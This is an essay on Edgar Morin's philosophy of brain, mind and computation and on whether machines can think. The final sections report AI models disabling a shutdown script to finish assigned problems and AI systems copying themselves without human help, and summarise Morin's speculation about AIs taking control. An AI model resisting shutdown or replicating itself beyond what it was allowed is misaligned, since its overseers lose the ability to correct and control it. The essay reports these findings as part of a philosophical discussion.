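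Morin thinks all societies combine rational and mythical thought, so culture does not simply make people more rational. Hunter-gatherers, for example, had an extensive practical knowledge of plants and animals and also surrounded their work with rites and myths. He traces much myth to the awareness of death. Writing then made it possible to correct a text and argue with it. He thinks thought flourished most where opposing ideas met, as in Athens in the fifth century BC or Amsterdam in the seventeenth century. This is a plausible account of why ideas multiply, but a few famous cities are not a test of it, because Morin does not compare them with equally lively places that produced little.

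### "I think, therefore I compute, therefore I am"

These steps explain why Morin expands Descartes's formula to *cogito ergo computo ergo sum*. Descartes starts from a self that is aware of itself, and Morin asks what makes that awareness possible. To say "I am tired", a person has to distinguish themselves from everything else and treat the "I" who speaks as the one who is tired. This requires separating and joining, which Morin thinks living beings were doing long before anyone could speak. Self-consciousness appears when that older activity becomes an object of thought.

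The word "therefore" in the formula marks an inference from thinking back to the living and computing it requires, which came much earlier in nature. Like *computo ergo sum*, the formula does not answer the sceptic. A system could also keep track of its own state without being aware of itself, so self-computation may be necessary for self-consciousness without being enough for it.

### Materialism, spiritualism and uniduality

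Morin sees the debate about brain and mind as a conflict between materialism and spiritualism. Materialists, as he describes them, regard the mind as a by-product of the brain with no effects of its own. In the nineteenth century, Karl Vogt said that thoughts are to the brain roughly what bile is to the liver or urine to the kidneys. Spiritualists regard the mind as an immaterial thing and the brain as subordinate to it. As neuroscience advanced, some of them, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, held that the mind works with the brain but is not its product.

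This leaves out materialists who think the mind is real and has effects. Functionalists, for example, identify a mental state by what it does, as when pain leads an animal to withdraw and protect a wound. Their view is much closer to Morin's than Vogt's is.

The evidence that the brain affects the mind is overwhelming, since drugs, surgery and electrical stimulation can all change or suspend mental activity. As evidence that the mind also affects the brain, Morin points to psychosomatic illness, weakened immunity in depression, hypnosis, and yogis who control their heartbeat. He concludes that brain and mind act on each other and that the mind has a "relative autonomy".

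A materialist can accept all these cases. If a yogi's intention is itself brain activity, then one process in the body has slowed another, and nothing has acted on the brain from outside it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this point into an argument against strong emergence. If every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then when a committee member wants to vote yes and raises a hand, activity in the brain and nerves is enough to raise it. Either the wish is part of that activity, or it has no effect on the movement, or the movement has two complete causes. Anyone who rejects all three options has to say that physical causes are sometimes not enough, and Morin's examples are not evidence of that.

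A weaker kind of autonomy avoids the problem. The same member could have voted by raising the other hand or by saying "aye", using different nerves and muscles. The wish explains what these actions have in common, which a list of the neurons involved in one of them would not. In this sense, the mind makes a difference without being a second force alongside the brain.

Morin also finds a paradoxical circle, in which the brain produces the mind and the mind produces the idea of the brain. This is not a recursion in Morin's own sense, because the idea of the brain is not the brain, and animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before anyone had a concept of one. Learning is a better example of recursion, because it changes the organ that learns. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire reported that trainees who qualified as London taxi drivers, after years of memorising streets,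 had gained grey matter in a part of the brain important for spatial memory, while trainees who failed had not.

Morin looks to physics to make an immaterial mind less mysterious. Information always needs a physical carrier, but it is not itself a quantity of matter or energy. For example, a song is the same song on vinyl and in a computer file. Organisation also has no weight of its own. Morin adds that a photon has no substance, but this example helps less, because a photon is as physical as a stone and no more like a thought than a stone is.

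The appeal to information and organisation is a good reply to the argument that thoughts must belong to a soul because they have no weight. But whirlpools and railway timetables are also organised and presumably feel nothing, so organisation alone doesn't explain why some of the brain's activity comes with experience. David Chalmers called this the "hard problem" of consciousness in 1995, and it is still unsolved.

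Morin adds culture as a third term beside brain and mind because he thinks the brain, like the mind, needs culture to develop fully. This part of his account comes closest to an explanation, because he names conditions whose effects researchers can compare, as they have done with language and literacy.

Uniduality rules out the views that the mind is nothing and that it is a separate thing, but it does not by itself explain how the mind arises. Jonas reports Junges's remark that, for Morin, the mind is a thinking activity and not a thinking substance. On that reading, there is one thing, a living brain in a body and a culture, and the duality lies in the two ways of describing it. The mind is then part of what the brain does, just as walking is something that legs do.

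Morin says that thought can be translated into the brain's computation but that something irreducible will always remain. He has shown only that something remains now. Solana Ruiz reports that Morin himself describes the chapter's result more modestly, as a "clarification" of the problem rather than a "solution", and accepts that part of it is still a mystery.

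## What follows for computer models of the mind and for machine intelligence?

Morin used the computer to help explain the brain, but decided that it could explain only part of it. In the fourth chapter of the 1986 volume, he says that artificial computation helped us recognise the brain as a giant computer but left us "aux portes" (at the threshold) of what is specific to the human brain. The mathematician Didier Dacunha-Castelle (2011) quotes the passage in an essay on Morin and logic.

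Whether a computer is a good model of the mind is a different question from whether a machine could have a mind. Forecasters' computers, for example, model storms well without being storms. Morin's list of differences between computers and living beings bears on both questions.

### What a computer lacks

| | Living being | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The brain evolved as part of the animal | People built the machine, and it remains outside them |
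| Source of the programme | Heredity and the being's own experience | People write it |
| Whose problems it solves | Its own, such as food, defence and survival | Those of its users |
| Self-production | It keeps making and replacing its own parts | Others make and repair it |
| Reproduction | It produces others of its kind | A factory builds the next one |

In the 1986 volume, Morin treats origin as the main difference between the brain and artificial computers, since the brain and the rest of the human being evolved together over tens of millions of years of animal life. In 1991 he added that artificial computers did not have curiosity, which stimulates thought. Solana Ruiz cites Morin's insistence on such differences as evidence that he never meant to reduce life to machinery.

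### How far the model goes

Morin also describes a practical limit in his 2004 essay on the epistemology of complexity. He says that the molecules in a cell, or the neurons in a brain, interact in such numbers that even a very advanced computer could not track them all. He calls this mere complication, as distinct from complexity.

How serious this limit is depends on how much detail a model needs. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons connected as they are in a real fly. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up the signals it receives and firing when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

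This model has no metabolism, hormones or hunger, and nothing in it maintains itself. It succeeds because it captures how neurons work on one another's results, which is what Morin meant by a computation of computations. It could not explain why a starving fly behaves differently from a fed one, because that depends on the state of the body. So the lack of life limits what a computer model can explain, but it can still be a good model of some things in the brain.

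### Calculation and reflection

Morin separately criticizes contemporary science in the 1986 volume. In a passage that Dacunha-Castelle quotes from page 124, he says that computation has gained a hold over thought in contemporary science, and that thought has lost much of its ability to reflect on itself. He argues that there is too much computation only because there is too little thought.

The passage equates computation with "calculating thought", which is much narrower than Morin's definition. If computation includes every operation that joins and separates signs, then reflection depends on it too, and it makes little sense to say that the growth of computation has diminished reflection. The complaint is clearer if it is about calculation in the ordinary sense.

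Dacunha-Castelle replies that there is never too much calculation, or rather mathematical modelling, unless people use it to hide something. He mentions poor theories in economics, empty talk in some social sciences and the manipulation of financial risk.

A simple case shows what each of them gets right. Suppose a bank holds ten loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if all ten depend on the same local employer, the chance could be close to 5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. As Morin would expect, the danger lies in the assumption of independence, which someone has to think to question, but only calculation shows how much that assumption matters.

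Dacunha-Castelle adds that public debate often suffers from too little calculation. Many people find it hard to weigh numerical information about uncertainty, or reject it without considering it. Morin had some sympathy with this point, since in 2000 he was shocked that chance appeared nowhere in school curricula.

### Does mathematics decipher the brain?

Dacunha-Castelle's main example of calculation that changes our view of the world is the work of the French logician Jean-Louis Krivine. It starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches every proof with a computer program and vice versa. For instance, a proof of "A and B" corresponds to a pair of items, one for A and one for B. A program that swaps the two items corresponds to a proof of "B and A" from "A and B".

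For a long time the correspondence covered only logic without the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. In 1990 Timothy Griffin (Dacunha-Castelle calls him "Godwin") found that this law corresponds to an instruction that lets a program stop what it is doing and jump elsewhere. Krivine set out to find programs for the axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests.

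Krivine also suggests that evolution has installed programmes in animal brains that help the animals survive, for example by finding their way around. On his view, doing mathematics means deciphering these programmes and using them for other purposes. Mathematical objects then exist in the brain, not in a separate realm as Platonists believe, and the computer is only a late product of this process. Dacunha-Castelle finds the view close to Morin's because both men regard the brain as a product of evolution and not as a computer.

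The correspondence between proofs and programs is a theorem, but it doesn't establish which programs a brain contains. Dacunha-Castelle therefore goes too far in saying that Krivine has shown the role of mathematics in the working of the brain beyond dispute. The idea that evolution put such programs in the brain doesn't refute Platonism either, since a Platonist can say that evolved programs are useful because they fit truths that would hold without any brains. Evolution also can't have produced a program for each of the infinitely many theorems. At most it has provided some basic operations from which people build the rest.

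### "As long as"

Morin returned to machines in 2001, in *L'Identité humaine* ("Human Identity"), the fifth volume of *La Méthode*. He says there that life was autonomous from the beginning, whereas machines began as wholly dependent tools and gained autonomy because it made them more useful. He expects machines to develop in two directions.

The first is artificial intelligence. Morin mentions software that changes with experience, and "neuronal" computers that might approach the brain in complexity and exceed it in calculating power. But he says they will remain radically different from the human mind as long as they are not sentient. The second is self-organisation. In 2001, machines could not reproduce, regenerate or free themselves from people, but Morin could imagine later ones that repaired themselves and eventually reproduced. He says that Turing foresaw machines that reproduce. But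 von Neumann worked out how a machine could do this, using a stored description of itself that it both follows and copies.

Morin describes two possible futures. In one, complex computers become collaborators that people can debate with, while machines take over routine work. In the other, artificial intelligences acquire bodies, form societies and take control. He adds that they might still need human qualities they lacked and use us without our noticing, so a machine would not have to be sentient to be dangerous.

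Morin leaves open the possibility that machines could think. His argument applies to them only "as long as they are not sentient," and he names one kind of machine that might be sentient, the android of science fiction.

Morin's remarks after the release of ChatGPT were about society and did not revise this position. In July 2023, soon after his 102nd birthday, he told Ginori (2023) of *La Repubblica* that democracy was in retreat and that information technology and artificial intelligence could help bring about a society of control and submission. In February 2024, in an article that isn't about AI, Morin (2024) attacked the "robotisation" of behaviour at work and the dominance of profit and of calculation, such as growth figures and opinion polls. A column in *Le Monde*, *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, continues his complaint of 1986 that knowledge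 has advanced while thinking has declined.

Others have since applied Morin's ideas to AI. Dueñas (2026), in *¿Miseria cognitiva o avance tecnológico?*, described AI as a case of what Morin called "blind intelligence", which calculates precisely but loses sight of the whole. But Morin used that phrase for a fault in human thinking, so it doesn't follow that machines have it.

### The argument in steps

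Morin never sets out his case against the thinking machine as a list of premises, but it comes to something like this:

1. Human thought arises from the brain's computation, with the help of language and culture.
2. The brain belongs to a living being that produces itself, acts for its own sake and feels.
3. Computation gives rise to thought like ours only in a being of this kind.
4. Existing machines are not beings of this kind.
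5. Therefore existing machines do not think as we do.

The third premise is the weak one. The first two describe how thought arose in human beings, but they don't show that this is the only way it could arise. People probably learned to count with the help of their fingers, yet a calculator can do arithmetic without any.

Some of the differences in the table are not essential to thought. People who can't have children think as well as anyone else, so thought does not require reproduction. Origin also matters less than Morin supposed. In 2010 Daniel Gibson and colleagues assembled a bacterial genome from synthetic DNA and put it into a cell of another species. The cell then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The researchers had copied most of the sequence from nature, but the cell was alive because of what it did, regardless of how its DNA got there. If a life can have an artificial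 origin in this sense, it is hard to see why a thought could not have one too.

Self-production and feeling are harder to dismiss, because every being that we know to think has both. By Morin's account, a bacterium produces itself but feels nothing, so self-production is not enough for feeling. Functionalists and those who think that consciousness depends on life disagree about whether feeling requires self-production.

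### Addition or digestion?

The dispute about machine minds is largely about whether thought is more like addition or digestion. A machine that simulates addition really adds, because addition is just getting from 2 and 3 to 5 by the right steps, but a machine that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything.

Functionalists say that it resembles addition. David Chalmers, who accepts that consciousness is a hard problem, gave an argument in 1995 that supports them. Suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before. If experience faded along the way, the person would at some stage describe bright colours while seeing only dim ones, and would be wrong about this even though nothing had disturbed their reasoning. Chalmers finds that hard to believe, and concludes that a system with the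 right organisation would have experience whatever its parts were made of.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the opposite view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, and that emotion is how this regulation feels from within. He doubts that anyone could make the chips Chalmers imagines, because neurons also consume energy, clear waste and react to the chemistry around them, and a chip that matched them in all this might have to be alive itself.

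Neither Chalmers nor Seth was replying to Morin, so comparing them with him requires interpretation. Seth's view is closer to Morin's, and his conclusion is also conditional. He thinks consciousness is unlikely in current kinds of AI but more plausible in machines that are more like brains or living things. But Seth thinks intelligence can exist without consciousness, whereas Morin calls consciousness inseparable from thought, so Morin has no good term for a machine that reasons very well but feels nothing.

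### The systems of 2026

The difference about programmes has held up least well of those on Morin's list. In 1986, the year of his book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train artificial neural networks. The procedure calculates how much each connection contributed to the error in the network's output, then adjusts them all slightly. Developers still train large language models this way. They write the training procedure and choose the data and the goal, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows.

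The developers may know very little about these rules, as a small case shows. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. They needed careful analysis to discover that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with formulas from trigonometry, a method nobody had given it. Morin's contrast between the explicit rules of computers and the implicit rules of cells fails here, because the rules of such a network exist only in the strengths of its connections.

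Morin's idea of machine work as routine calculation is no longer tenable either. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that uses the correspondence between proofs and programs to let a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

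That checking is routine, but finding the proof was not. With only ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the first version of this proof ran to 17 million lines. No machine could find it by trying every path. Claude needed what Morin called strategy. Morin defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems in complex conditions, and by that definition Claude is intelligent. The proof also poses a problem for Krivine's theory, because evolution installed nothing in Claude, although Claude learned from the writings of people in whom evolution may have installed something.

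Programs have reproduced only part of curiosity as Morin described it. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching situations it could not yet predict. It learned to get through about a third of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. Yuri Burda and colleagues later put a similar program in a maze with a television that showed random pictures, and it tended to stop exploring and stay in front of the screen. The programs' behaviour counts as curiosity, but it doesn't grow out of affection and a need to communicate, as Morin thought curiosity does in people.

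It is less clear for whom a machine solves problems. Andler and Khamassi (2025) note how hard it is to define autonomy in present AI. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of mathematical problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script. A model that has learned to complete tasks might do this just to finish the one it was given, even though it looks like self-preservation. A bacterium has no task set from outside, and everything it does serves to keep it alive, whereas the models' survival did not depend on the answers to the problems.

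Machines have made almost no progress towards self-production. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that two AI systems could set up working copies of themselves without human help, one in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. But the copies were software, and they needed computers and electricity that people had provided. In this respect they resemble viruses, which need a cell's equipment to reproduce. A language model does not make its own chips or replace them when they fail. Networks of automated mines, factories and power stations could one day make and replace their own chips, which would come close to what Morin imagined in 2001.

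A model's skill at mathematics is little evidence of whether it has feelings, since Seth and many functionalists agree that a system can solve problems without having experiences. The model's own reports are also weak evidence, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about pain, joy and fear, and developers train it in how to talk about itself. It could describe feelings convincingly without having any, or deny feelings that it had.
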